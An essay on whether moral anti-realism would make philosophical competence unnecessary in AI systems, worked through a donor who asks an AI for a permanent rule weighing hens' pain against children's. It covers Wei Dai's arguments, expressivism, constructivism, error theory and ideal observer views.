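# Would moral anti-realism make philosophical competence in AI unnecessary?

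## The question and the terms it uses

Moral anti-realism is a family of views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true independently of what people think or want. Some of them, including some who extend the view to other philosophical questions, conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) has no need to be good at ethics. If ethical questions have no correct answers, only answers that people choose, then it seems an AI can ask the people it serves and do as they say.

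Suppose a donor asks an AI to write a permanent rule for how much her foundation should weigh the interests of animals against those of people. The AI might write that relieving a given amount of pain in a hen counts a tenth as much as relieving it in a child, or a thousandth as much, or just as much. Trustees will apply the number to every grant after her death. If no weight is correct, does the AI still need to reason well about ethics?

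### Realism and its rivals

A moral realist would reject the supposition. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On that view, the donor's question may well have an answer, perhaps a rough one, that she and the AI could both miss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes two broad ways to disagree with moral realism. One is to deny that moral properties such as wrongness exist at all. The other is to accept that they exist but hold that minds in some way constitute them.

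Error theorists deny that moral properties exist. They think that a person who says "a hen counts for a tenth" is trying to state a moral fact and fails, because there are none. They treat moral talk much as an atheist treats talk of God. Noncognitivists also reject moral facts, but they don't think the speaker is mistaken, because they think moral judgements don't aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, an early noncognitivist, someone who calls stealing wrong is in effect mentioning stealing in a disapproving tone. The main modern form of noncognitivism is expressivism, the view that moral claims express attitudes or plans rather than report facts. On this view, the donor who says "a tenth" is expressing a plan for her money. Some modern noncognitivists still let people call moral claims true, because they hold a thin theory of truth, on which anyone entitled to say that cruelty is wrong is equally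 entitled to say that it is true that cruelty is wrong.

Subjectivism, in the broad sense used here, is the view that moral facts exist but depend on minds, because the attitudes of a person or group make moral claims true. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this broad family "non-objectivism" and keeps "subjectivism" for the narrower thesis that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitudes.) Constructivism, a close relative, is the view that what a person has reason to do follows from values that person already holds. Philosophers dispute whether these mind-dependent views count as anti-realism. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, for example, defines a realist as anyone who thinks that moral judgements can be true and often are, which includes many subjectivists.

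The dispute over labels matters less to the donor than whether there is a fact for her number to match. There is none if error theory or expressivism is right, but if subjectivism or constructivism is right, there is a fact about what her attitudes support or what follows from the things she already values. She could get that fact wrong, as people often do with facts about themselves. So only some anti-realist views imply that there is no correct answer. All of them share the weaker claim that no answer is correct independently of what people think and want.

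### Asking the donor

The donor is the AI's principal, the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Finding out what a principal wants is called preference elicitation, which includes asking her, offering her choices and watching what she does. The AI might ask the donor for a weight outright, or it might offer her pairs of grants, such as one that helps a thousand hens and one that helps ten children, and infer the weight from her choices. The two methods may give different answers. *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* (2023), a forum post largely sympathetic to the idea that people can leave ethics to an obedient AI, lists as an open question what to do when people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked.

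What the donor says this afternoon may also differ from her choice on reflection, meaning what she would choose with better information, clearer thought and enough time. She may never have seen a battery farm or considered whether she objects to the pain or to the cages.

Philosophical competence is skill at reasoning about questions that have no agreed method of settlement, including the ability to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. This is close to a definition that a commenter proposed under Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), that philosophy consists of whatever domains lack a consensus on clear criteria of success. The definition used here doesn't require the questions to have correct answers. So even if no weight is correct, the donor's question calls for philosophical competence, if it calls for any competence.

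### The tempting inference

The argument from anti-realism is that there is no correct weight, so the AI has nothing to get wrong, and asking is therefore enough.

A cruder version of it is the slogan "If there is no objective morality, then anything goes". The blog post *Don't be objective about your subjectivity* attributes this slogan to people who have made their ethics subjective but not their metaethics. That seems right, because "anything goes" sounds like a permission, and a permission is itself a moral verdict. Someone who thinks that no moral verdict holds independently of human attitudes should not make an exception for this one.

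The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to anti-realism, gives a much stronger version of the argument in an essay on why anti-realists should bother with ethics. Moral philosophers usually treat intuitions about cases as data and look for a principle that fits them, much as a statistician fits a curve. Statisticians prefer a simple curve to one that wiggles through every point because the simple one is typically a better guide to the truth. In ethics, the anti-realist says, there is no truth for the curve to track, so we could skip the principle and do whatever seems reasonable in each case, which would fit the intuitions perfectly. Several of Carlsmith's realist friends have told him that if they became anti-realists, their commitment to consistency would be among the first things they gave up.

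A person can decline to systematize her values, but she cannot have an inconsistent policy, because no such policy exists. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who resolves to consider everybody equally in all cases and also to do extra for friends. Suppose that the donor likewise tells the AI that equal pains count equally whoever feels them, that a caged hen suffers as much as a child with a broken arm, and that the foundation should still relieve the child first because the child's pain counts for more. No rule satisfies all three claims, whether or not she values consistency, and if the AI asks her again, she may repeat the same things.

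This does not get the defender of ethics very far on its own. Logic can show the donor that she has to give something up, but not what. Many charges of inconsistency also concern something looser than contradiction, such as intransitive preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The standard objection is that such a person can be "money pumped", meaning she will pay a little for each trade until she is back where she started, but poorer. Carlsmith finds this argument less convincing than he used to, because strict cycles seem rare in real life, people who see one coming can decline to trade, and making the preferences consistent means giving up a real preference. He is also unconvinced that anti-realists do ethics simply because they like their values tidy, since that preference seems trivial next to suffering and death.

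The donor also can't decide each case as it comes up, as people usually can while they are alive, because she has asked for a permanent rule. When the trustees meet a kind of animal farming that nobody foresaw, they won't be able to ask her what seems reasonable.

### The argument against it

The opposing argument needs no moral facts. It starts from what principals care about:

1. Principals care which answer their AI adopts. The donor does not become indifferent between a tenth and a thousandth on learning that no fact picks between them.
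2. Principals would disown some of the answers they now give. The donor might say "a thousandth" because she misjudged what hens can feel, or because a clever salesman for the poultry industry had just left the room.
3. Finding out which answers they would disown takes reasoning of a philosophical kind: drawing out what a principle implies, noticing that two commitments clash, asking whether a difference between cases is one the principal cares about, and spotting an argument that persuades without supporting its conclusion.
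4. An AI that acts for principals or advises them must therefore do that reasoning or rely on someone who does.

The premise that principals care is hard to reject, and Carlsmith relies on a very similar one in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Whether they would disown some of their answers is partly an empirical question. The main dispute is over whether philosophical reasoning is what identifies those answers. Someone who favors elicitation can reply that the AI should give the donor the facts about hens, wait a week and ask again. Whether or not she changes her mind, the AI then has its answer without anyone having done philosophy. The obvious rejoinder is that someone had to decide which facts to show her, in what order, and when to stop. The argument alone cannot settle whether those decisions require philosophical skill or only ordinary care.

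Anti-realism may even make philosophical competence more important. Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* observes that a powerful AI could have almost any final goals, and will probably have the wrong ones unless its makers have some way of putting the right ones in. The same may be partly true of ways of doing philosophy. If there were a moral truth that every capable reasoner converged on, a capable AI might find it without much help. If there is no such truth, an AI could reason its way to a weight that the donor would hate without making an error by its own standards.

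### Three readings of "need"

The claim that an AI needs philosophical competence could mean that the AI itself must be competent, or it will serve its principals badly. It could also mean that someone in the process must be competent, though that might be the donor or an ethicist she hires. Or it could mean that people must solve the philosophical problem before anyone builds powerful AI.

The numbered argument supports only the claim about the process. Its conclusion is that the AI must do the reasoning or rely on someone who does, and a donor advised by a good ethicist meets that requirement.

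People who work on AI safety already divide along these lines. Dai describes the views of four people he knows, without naming them. One expects the first developer of human-level AI to gain a big lead, use it to copy human minds into computers, and leave philosophy to the copies. That person accepts that someone must be philosophically competent but denies that it must be the AI. Another thinks that making AI philosophically competent will not be very hard, and has an idea for doing it but is too busy to publish it. A third keeps the problem in mind while working on other things. The fourth calls it important and neglected but feels better suited to intent alignment, which aims to make an AI that tries to do what its principal intends.

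The claim about timing can also be separated from the others. *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* says that its author once thought it highly important to solve metaethics before transformative AI arrived, and then met someone who argued that an aligned AI at least as good at metaethics could take over the thinking. That argument opposes only the need to solve metaethics first, since it assumes that the AI is competent at it. Another commenter under Dai's post argues that if there is no right way to do philosophy, people had better work out which ways they endorse before they hand the job to agents smarter than themselves.

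Evidence for one reading is therefore not evidence for the others. An experiment in which people's moral answers shift with the wording of the question suggests that someone should check the answers, but not who should do it. A test in which an AI reasons badly about ethics does not show that its principals reason any better. Centuries of deadlock in moral philosophy make it doubtful that anyone can solve the problem in advance, but they do not show whether anyone needs to.

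Putting the competence in the AI may also conflict with aligning it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI trained to hold certain values would suppress any philosophical reasoning that cast doubt on them. This is a conjecture about training, but if it is right, the AI's makers cannot assume that it will be both aligned and good at philosophy.

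### Where the argument comes from

The worry about AI and philosophy owes much to Dai, who is better known for his work in cryptography. In February 2019 he set it out in a short forum post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A good long-term future, he argues, depends on getting right many philosophical questions that people find hard to answer. He could think of three ways for AI to go well in this respect, and other people had since supplied two more:

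1. People solve all the important philosophical problems ahead of time and program in the solutions.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans who do the philosophy.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and before space colonization, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years reflecting.
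5. AIs are corrigible to their users, which is to say that they accept correction and ask when unsure. Enough users care about philosophy, and the AIs keep those users safe and secure them a fair share of resources until they have worked things out.

Each route has a problem. Dai had spent years on decision theory and anthropic reasoning (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence), and he wrote in 2023 that neither he nor anyone else had fully solved either. He also reported little progress on metaphilosophy. Learning from humans is risky because humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognize good philosophy, so an AI might learn to produce arguments that merely look right. A worldwide halt would take extraordinary coordination. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah found corrigible AI the most promising route, but it works only if users' values and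 judgement remain sound in a fast-changing world. Dai calls the ways they might fail to do so "human safety problems".

One reader said that Dai's argument was an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had only listed the routes that he and others could think of, and that repeated failure to find an easy one is some evidence that the problem is hard. That is fair, though the evidence is modest. Another reader asked why a merely good future, rather than the best one, should take so much philosophy. Dai granted a significant chance that it does not, but said he would rather not rely on luck.

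Anti-realism seems to avoid all this because Dai's argument starts from the need to get questions right. If ethical questions have no right answers, there is nothing to solve in advance, nothing for the AI to learn to solve, and no reason to stop the world for a million years. That leaves corrigible AI without the demanding conditions, where the users say what they want and the AIs do it.

But moral anti-realism is a view about morality, so there can still be a fact about whether a hen feels pain, and the weight the donor assigns depends a good deal on that fact. Anti-realism is also a contested philosophical position. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai lists six positions and declines to choose among them. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* urges people who understand the difficulty not to let company leaders or officials accept AI plans with hidden philosophical assumptions.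 A plan that only asks the donor for a number, on the ground that no number is correct, contains such a hidden assumption.

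## Whether people can be wrong about values that no fact settles

The case against simply asking the donor assumes that she would reject some of her current answers. An anti-realist may well object that if no weight for a hen's pain is correct, then "a thousandth" is no more mistaken than "a tenth", and it is hard to see what she could later find wrong with either.

But people arrive at their values through beliefs, inferences and guesses about themselves, and these can be wrong in the ordinary way even if the values cannot.

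### Mistakes that need no moral facts

Suppose the donor says "a thousandth" because she believes that hens barely feel pain. That is a belief about hens, and it may be false. If she would give a different number on learning the truth, her present number rests on a mistake. (If she would say "a thousandth" anyway, the belief was doing no work, and correcting it changes nothing.)

She might also reason badly from true beliefs. She knows that a hen's brain is much smaller than a child's and concludes that the hen's pain must be smaller in proportion. That follows only if pain grows with brain size, which she doesn't believe, since she doesn't think a broken arm hurts a large man more than a small child.

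Her commitments may conflict without her having noticed. She gives a hen's pain a thousandth of the weight of a child's, but she insists that no number of hens should come before a child. At a thousandth, the pain of 1,001 hens outweighs the same pain in one child, and any weight above zero gives a similar result with enough hens. She has to give up the weight, the rule that children come first, or adding pains together.

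The donor may misread her own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about belief. Whether a woman called Mary believes something does not depend on anyone judging that she does, and most people would accept that Mary herself could be wrong about it. Caring seems at least as easy to misjudge. The donor might mistake an afternoon's tiredness for indifference to hens, or discover that her apparent concern for hens was mostly dislike of the companies that farm them.

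She may also apply a concept in a way she would take back on reflection. Suppose she asks for a rule about suffering, and she counts a hen's broken leg as suffering but not the hen's frustration at having nowhere to nest. The AI asks whether a prisoner in solitary confinement suffers if nobody hurts him. She says he does, and after some thought she decides that the hen's frustration should count too. She has learned nothing new about hens, and her earlier statements did not contradict each other. If she had instead distinguished the prisoner from the hen, it would be much less clear that she had made a mistake.

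A biologist could correct the belief about pain, and a friend might notice the tiredness, without doing any philosophy. The bad inference, the conflicting commitments and the withdrawn use of "suffering" are closer to a philosopher's work, because someone has to find the premise that the donor is relying on or the case that would make her reconsider. But each of the five is a mistake only in light of something else that the donor believes, wants or would accept, so they do not show that a person who made none of them could still be wrong.

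### Dai's six possibilities

A further question is whether there is a right way to form values, and Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* comes close to sorting metaethical positions by their answers. He mostly sets aside the academic dispute over what moral words mean, because its implications for the questions he cares about are unclear.

In the first possibility, there are facts about what everyone should value, just as there may be facts about which decision theory to use. Sufficiently advanced civilizations tend to discover these facts, so most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. The donor's number is then literally right or wrong.

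The second also holds that moral facts exist, but gives them less influence over what people do. Most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover moral facts and find them motivating, but that part does not fully control their actions, so they end up with a mix of shared moral values and idiosyncratic ones. The donor might see what the right weight is and still want to leave extra money to the children's hospital in her home town.

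On the third view, there is nothing that everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn things that are not yet preferences into preferences. Dai's examples of such things include emotions, drives, fuzzy moral intuitions and circular preferences. The facts might also cover what he calls ontological crises, in which a person's values concern something she no longer believes exists. If the donor cared about hens because she thought they had souls, and she no longer believes in souls, there would be a right way for her to decide what to value now.

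The fourth possibility is that those facts don't exist either. All the donor can do is think about what she wants her future self, or her AI, to want, until she makes up her mind in a way that depends on her psychology. But wherever she starts, she arrives at the same reflective equilibrium, the state in which her particular judgements and general principles fit together, so she can reasonably call the result her real values. One commenter proposed adding a possibility in which humans share values but intelligent beings in general do not. Dai treated this as a subdivision of the fourth or fifth. It would still matter for the AI, because if humans share values, the AI could learn about the donor's values by studying other people's.

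In the fifth, reflection diverges, meaning that the donor's conclusions depend on the order in which she meets the arguments, or on whether she had a cup of coffee first. There are still facts about rationality, but the donor is not already rational, and only agents who are can point to a consistent set of preferences as their "real values".

In the sixth, there are no normative facts of any kind, not even about rationality. Dai illustrates this by saying that no theory of decision-making does better than every other in every situation, and that there is no obvious or widely agreed way to say which is best overall. A commenter thought the first claim almost certain, because for any theory, one can imagine a world in which a powerful being destroys whoever uses it. Ranking the theories would require deciding how much each imaginable world counts.

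| Possibility | Dai's label | Are there better and worse ways to form values? | Work left for competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts about what everyone should value, which most advanced beings discover | Realist | Yes, and the right values are the same for everyone | Finding the facts, though a capable AI may find them unaided |
| 2. The same kind of facts, with only partial control over what people do | Realist | Yes, for the shared part | Finding the facts and working out the compromise with everything else a person wants |
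| 3. Facts only about how to turn drives and intuitions into preferences | Relativist | Yes, and the results differ from person to person | Finding the method, then applying it to each principal |
| 4. No such facts, but each person's reflection converges | Subjectivist | Only in how well they lead her to her own end point | Helping her to reflect, or predicting where she would end up |
| 5. Reflection diverges | Moral anti-realist | There is no best end point, but mistakes on the way remain | Removing the mistakes and showing her where different routes lead |
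| 6. No normative facts, even about rationality | Normative anti-realist | Only by standards that someone happens to hold | Facts and logic, and whatever else the principal asks for |

Dai uses labels more narrowly than usual. The last four possibilities all deny that there are facts about what everyone should value, so many philosophers would call all four anti-realist.

The third view leaves the most work for philosophical competence. Under the first, once anyone finds the answer, everybody else can copy it, but under the third the donor cannot copy her neighbor's values. Somebody has to find the right method without an agreed way to check it, then apply it to her particular mix of feelings. The AI cannot confirm the result by asking her, either. When a commenter asked how the third view differed from the fourth, Dai answered that under the third a person could reach a stable equilibrium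 and still have reflected wrongly, ending up with "wrong values for them". The commenter asked how values could be wrong if there is no fact about which values are wrong, and suggested an intermediate position, on which each person has values that she in particular should hold. That seems to describe the third view better.

Under the fourth, by contrast, the donor's settled view is the standard, so giving her time and peace to think might be enough. Under the sixth, even a settled view has no more authority than a hasty one. The AI can correctly tell her that hens feel pain, or that two of her claims conflict, but there is no fact about whether she ought to care.

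Someone who thinks that philosophical questions have no correct answers will reject the third possibility, since a correct method of forming values would be a philosophical fact. Dai argues for it only briefly, saying it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. But strange things can be true, and the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are facts about rationality. So the third possibility shows how much competence could matter without moral facts, but it cannot be used against a thoroughgoing anti-realist, who has to be answered using the fourth, fifth and sixth.

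In the thread under *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai suggests that AI designers should explain, for each position that someone plausibly holds, why the outcome would be at least acceptable if that position were true. This advice doesn't require choosing a position. A plan that just asks the donor for a number does well enough under the sixth position, but under the third it would permanently preserve whatever she had got wrong.

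### Constructivism

On constructivism, which Sharon Street and others defend, a person can be wrong about her reasons in much the way she can be wrong about a theorem. Her values supply the axioms, but she does not decide what follows from them. Suppose the donor holds that pain matters only because of how it feels. Then she is wrong if she also thinks that a hen's pain counts for less simply because a bird is feeling it, and she might not see this for years.

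Working out what follows from someone's values is less mechanical than the comparison with theorems suggests, because people don't state their values as a list of axioms. Someone first has to decide whether "pain matters because of how it feels" is really one of the donor's values or just something she said when asked, and that takes interpretation as well as logic.

Constructivism also limits what can count as an error. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, discusses what Street calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose beliefs and desires are deviant but fit together perfectly. Allan Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to maximize the suffering of others. If a person's reasons come entirely from his own values, this Caligula is not making a mistake, and an AI that reasoned superbly about what his values imply would only make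 him more dangerous. Constructivism therefore supports the claim that principals need competent help to get what they value, but it gives no assurance that the rest of us will like the result.

### Error under expressivism

Expressivism seems to offer the best case for merely asking people what they value. If "a hen counts for a tenth" expresses an attitude or a plan rather than reporting a fact, it is hard to see what could make it wrong. In a November 2025 comment under *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai wrote that if noncognitivism in general is true, people cannot be wrong about their values, and it does not matter how they should think about them. He worried that alignment researchers who ignore how people should think about their values have in effect assumed noncognitivism, which he was not recommending. That assumption would be disastrous, on his view, if people can be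 wrong and need an AI's help to avoid moral errors.

A. J. Ayer might have accepted Dai's conclusion, but most later expressivists would not. Simon Blackburn's project, which he calls quasi-realism, is to show that an expressivist can sincerely say the things that ordinary people say about morality, including "I might be mistaken". His 1998 account of moral doubt starts with the qualities he admires in a judge: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be smug to exempt himself. When he wonders whether he is mistaken, he is wondering whether his opinion would survive if he had more of them.

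Bex-Priestley pictures this as a hall of possible observers, with the better informed further north and the more sensitive further east. When the donor doubts her "thousandth", she is looking north-east from her place in the hall and wondering whether the observers there still say it. The observer she most admires may in turn admire someone further on. This chain might end with an observer who is content where she is, but it might also go on forever or run in a circle. Bex-Priestley says that if the chain is endless, the truth is whatever the observers never overturn after a certain point, and if it is circular, the truth is whatever everyone in the circle agrees on.

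Expressivists can also follow Gibbard in treating moral beliefs as plans. Beddor (2020) explains in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that a person can coherently want both to spend the afternoon in the library and to stay at home all day, but she cannot coherently plan to do both. On this view, conflict among moral judgements is therefore a defect even if they report no facts. A donor who plans to add up hens' pains, counting each at a thousandth of a child's, and also plans never to put hens before a child cannot carry out both plans.

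Blackburn's account has trouble with a rarer kind of error. Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), grants that it can explain many of our worries about being wrong, but objects to how it handles what he calls fundamental error. A belief is stable if the believer would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement, and she is in fundamental error if the belief is both stable and mistaken. The ideally coherent Caligula seems to be in that position. But if being mistaken just means that some improvement would change one's mind, the donor cannot think this about herself, because her belief would have to be both stable and unstable. She can say that Caligula is beyond correction but must deny that she could be. Egan thinks this is the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid.

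Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. He says that a judgement that survives every real improvement is true, but one that survives every change its owner would regard as an improvement may not be. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, finds this reply sound but incomplete. Like Sebastian Köhler before him, he thinks that Blackburn still has to explain what state of mind a person is in when she thinks that she might be stably wrong. Ridge's own answer distinguishes "could" from "would". The donor can think that her view will in fact survive every improvement while admitting a small chance that it won't, just as she can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow without ruling out a catastrophe. She contradicts herself only if she is completely certain that nothing could ever change her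 mind, and such certainty is smug whatever metaethical view she holds.

Bex-Priestley doesn't think this rescues quasi-realism. He argues that even a modest expressivist has to accept that if her judgement is in fact stable, it is true. No realist would accept that. He thinks an expressivist could respond by hoping that everyone's improvements lead to the same judgements, by saying that truth is relative to where a person's inquiry ends, or by accepting that she has a guarantee against fundamental error that others lack. He picks the last and thinks it harmless, because he can still doubt any particular opinion he holds.

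Beddor holds that "I might be mistaken" expresses the speaker's uncertainty, just as "it might be raining" does. He rejects the assumption behind the whole exchange, that it describes what an improved version of her would think. The donor can then say without contradiction that her view might be wrong even if it survived every improvement, because she can be less than certain of it on that supposition. This seems to me to fit better with how people talk. It also answers Mark Schroeder's objection that Blackburn's account makes "it might not be wrong to eat meat" equivalent to "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an idealized agent", although expressivists normally insist that saying something is wrong is different from reporting one's own disapproval.

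Others try to make the asymmetry less of a problem. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, appeals to indeterminacy when two reasonable outlooks conflict fundamentally. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) argues that a quasi-realist can be as humble about his own side of a moral disagreement as he asks others to be about theirs.

The donor can ignore most of this dispute, because it is not about ordinary error. Egan, Blackburn, Ridge, Bex-Priestley and Beddor all accept that an expressivist can make sense of the thought that she might change her mind if she knew more or reasoned better. So Dai's remark is too strong as a claim about noncognitivism in general. The researchers he criticizes are assuming something closer to the idea that people's present answers need no improvement, which is not part of expressivism.

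By definition, no change that the donor would endorse could cure a fundamental error, so an AI that works only through changes she endorses could not correct one, however good it was at philosophy. The possibility of such an error matters more to other people, who have to decide whether an AI should serve someone like Caligula at all.

### Whether an expressivist can be half sure

Beddor's solution assumes that an expressivist can be uncertain about morality. This assumption needs defending, and it also matters in practice. If the donor is torn evenly between a tenth and a thousandth, an AI might suggest the average, about a twentieth. That calculation makes sense only if her uncertainty behaves like probability.

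Michael Smith raised the best-known difficulty in 2002. Moral judgements vary in both certitude (how confident a person is) and importance (how wrong she thinks the act is). The donor might be nearly sure that neglecting hens is slightly wrong, or half sure that it is very wrong. If a moral judgement is just disapproval, it can vary only in strength, so nothing distinguishes these two states of mind. Beddor, citing Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, adds a second problem. Rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, but it is doubtful that degrees of disapproval do, or even that "0.8 disapproval" means anything.

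Andrew Sepielli answered Smith by building on another of Gibbard's ideas, that to judge an act wrong is to take some attitude towards blaming people for it. The judgment's importance is how severe the blame is, and its certitude is how strongly the person favors that blame. A donor who is nearly sure that neglecting hens is slightly wrong strongly favors mild blame, and one who is half sure that it is very wrong moderately favors severe blame.

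To address the remaining problem, about probability, Beddor replaces favoring with planning, which is more like belief. On one theory, a plan is a belief about what one will do that disposes one to try to do it. Being 0.8 sure that neglect is wrong would then mean being 0.8 sure that one will blame people for it, and ordinary probability applies. On Michael Bratman's rival theory, a plan is a set of dispositions to do the thing, to look for the means, and not to keep reopening the question. Dispositions come in degrees. A statue is more fragile the larger the share of knocks and drops that would break it, and a plan is firmer the larger the share of relevant cases in which the person acts on it. These shares follow the basic laws of probability, because they are never negative, they reach 100% for anything a person cannot fail to do, and the shares for alternatives that exclude each other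 add up. Beddor credits this argument to Simon Goldstein and admits that much in it can be disputed.

A referee pointed out to Beddor that someone could say, apparently without contradiction, that she fully intends to blame people who eat meat but is unsure whether they do wrong. On his theory, that should make no sense. Beddor doubts that it does, and replies that if it does, every expressivist has the same problem, since disapproval or any other attitude can be substituted for the plan to blame. The second reply is a fair defense against other expressivists, but it doesn't answer someone who already doubted expressivism.

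So expressivists have a workable, though not settled, theory of moral uncertainty. The theory also implies that there is a kind of doubt no adviser can remove. Beddor imagines a person choosing between careers as a surgeon and as a philosopher who would still be torn if she knew every fact about both. The donor might be similarly torn about hens. An AI could show her every farm and every consequence of each weight she might give the hens, and by her own standards nothing more she could learn would help. More reasoning may then be useless, and she will have to pick. Philosophical competence would still help in telling whether she has reached that point or has just grown tired of the question.

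### What is left after error theory

An error theorist would say that none of these repairs helps, because any moral claim about how much a hen counts is untrue, however carefully the donor arrived at it. If the donor agrees, she might stop making moral claims. But she would still have a foundation and dislike the thought of hens in pain, and her trustees would still need a number. She can give them one as a statement of what she wants done with her money.

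After the change of vocabulary, she can still make all the mistakes described earlier. She can be wrong about hens and about what her instructions imply, issue instructions that conflict, misjudge what she wants, or use "suffering" in a way that she would take back. But she loses the thought that she *ought* to want one thing rather than another.

It is less clear that she can still think she ought to reason well. Some philosophers argue that error theory is either true of both moral norms and norms of reasoning or true of neither. They say it fails for reasoning, because it would be absurd to claim that nobody ever has a reason to believe anything, and so it fails for morality too. *Epistemology Shmepistemology* replies on behalf of the moral error theorist that one can be an error theorist about morality and an expressivist about norms of reasoning, because their foundational norms differ.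 When such a person tells the donor that her inference from brain size is bad, she is expressing a standard, not reporting a fact. If that combination is stable, someone who gives up moral claims can still criticize arguments, though she has to concede that no fact makes an argument good.

### Whose standard of competence

Philosophical competence is supposed to be skill at reasoning well. If standards of good reasoning are also a matter of choice, there seems to be no standard for "well". An AI that set the donor's number by reading tea leaves would be competent by the standards of tea-leaf reading. If so, extending anti-realism to all of philosophy would make the word "competence" meaningless as well as making competence unnecessary.

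The practice of philosophy lends this some support. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai recalls that as a cryptography intern he broke a random number generator that someone in another department had invented, and the inventor gave up the design. Critics can rarely refute a philosophical view so decisively. Usually the most they can do is show that it has an implication that people find hard to accept, and someone who is willing to accept the implication has not been refuted. If the donor accepts that 1,001 hens outweigh a child, the critic has no further argument.

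The natural reply is that principals' own standards are enough. The donor would reject her number if she learned that it came from tea leaves, a false belief about hens or a flawed argument, and she doesn't need an objective fact about good reasoning to do so. An AI that avoids such results serves her better by her own standards. Her "Fine" is consistent with this. It may settle the matter for her, but only because someone worked out the implication and put it to her.

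I find this reply convincing for a single donor on an ordinary day, but it depends on the donor. A donor might say that her first reaction is final and that no further thought would count as an improvement. Bex-Priestley remarks that it is easy to imagine people so stuck in their ways, and that most of them are not very admirable. The AI needs hardly any competence to serve such a donor, since it can ask once and write down the answer. So if the reply is right, how much competence the AI needs depends on what its principals care about. Most people seem to mind being misinformed or tricked, though how much they would revise is a matter for experiments.

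The reply also means that an AI can be called competent only by a particular person's standards. This does not by itself defeat the reply. A lawyer can be good at both French and English law although the two systems disagree, and an AI might likewise reason one way for the donor and another for her brother. But if the brother is a trustee, and he and the donor disagree about what counts as a good argument, the principle that each person's standards are enough for that person does not determine whose standards should govern the foundation.

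The case is harder when the donor's standards change. Ridge distinguishes three senses in which a belief would survive a series of improvements. The changes might be ones that the person would call improvements by her current standards, by her standards at the end, or by the standards she holds when each change happens. He prefers the third sense for Egan's argument, because a belief that is stable in that sense leaves its owner no rational way to abandon it.

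Suppose the poultry salesman returns and persuades the donor that the people who work with hens know them best. She counts it as an improvement to defer to them. They then persuade her that most talk of suffering in hens is sentimental, and by then she thinks it an improvement to be less sentimental. She approves of each step as she takes it, and of the whole series at the end. Only the standards she holds today, before he persuades her, would condemn it. Suppose also that the salesman hides nothing, since she might disown the result if she found out, for example, that he was paying the experts.

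The AI could protect her by holding her to her current standards, but that would also block changes she might later be glad of. A donor who trusts anecdotes and distrusts statistics would never learn to use statistics if learning to trust them didn't look like an improvement by her current standards. There are therefore at least three ways to apply her own standards, and they disagree in just the cases where she most needs help. She may have no view about which to use. The AI can ask her, but it would have to explain the choice well enough for her to answer, and she would still be answering by her current standards.

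## Working out what people would choose on reflection

The donor's present standards may be poor, and a salesman may shape her later ones, so the AI needs another way to tell which of her answers she would disown. Many philosophers have described an improved judge whose verdict is supposed to settle such questions. If one of their theories is right, there is a definite answer for the AI to find, even though no weight is correct independently of what people think and want.

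### Improved judges

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows and can picture all nonmoral facts, has no personal stake and no strong passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts from the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was wrong. Richard Brandt took up the idea in his early work, mainly as a test of whether a moral judgement is correct.

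Firth's observer is nobody in particular, so the donor could ask why a stranger's reaction should decide what happens to her money. Later theories, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" views, idealize the person herself. Rosati includes theories by Brandt and Peter Railton. On these views, a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she had full information about what each of her possible lives would be like.

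Railton defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she were vividly informed about her situation and made no errors of reasoning. A forum post co-written by crazy88 uses a trip to the cinema to show why the informed self's advice matters, rather than what she wants for herself. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her informed self already knows them and has no desire to look. Likewise, a fully informed donor would have no need to visit a battery farm, but she might advise the actual donor to visit one before writing her rule.

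The symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) contains two further versions. David Lewis's paper, reprinted under the same title as Lewis (2009), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis recognizes that this leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Lewis required perfect powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

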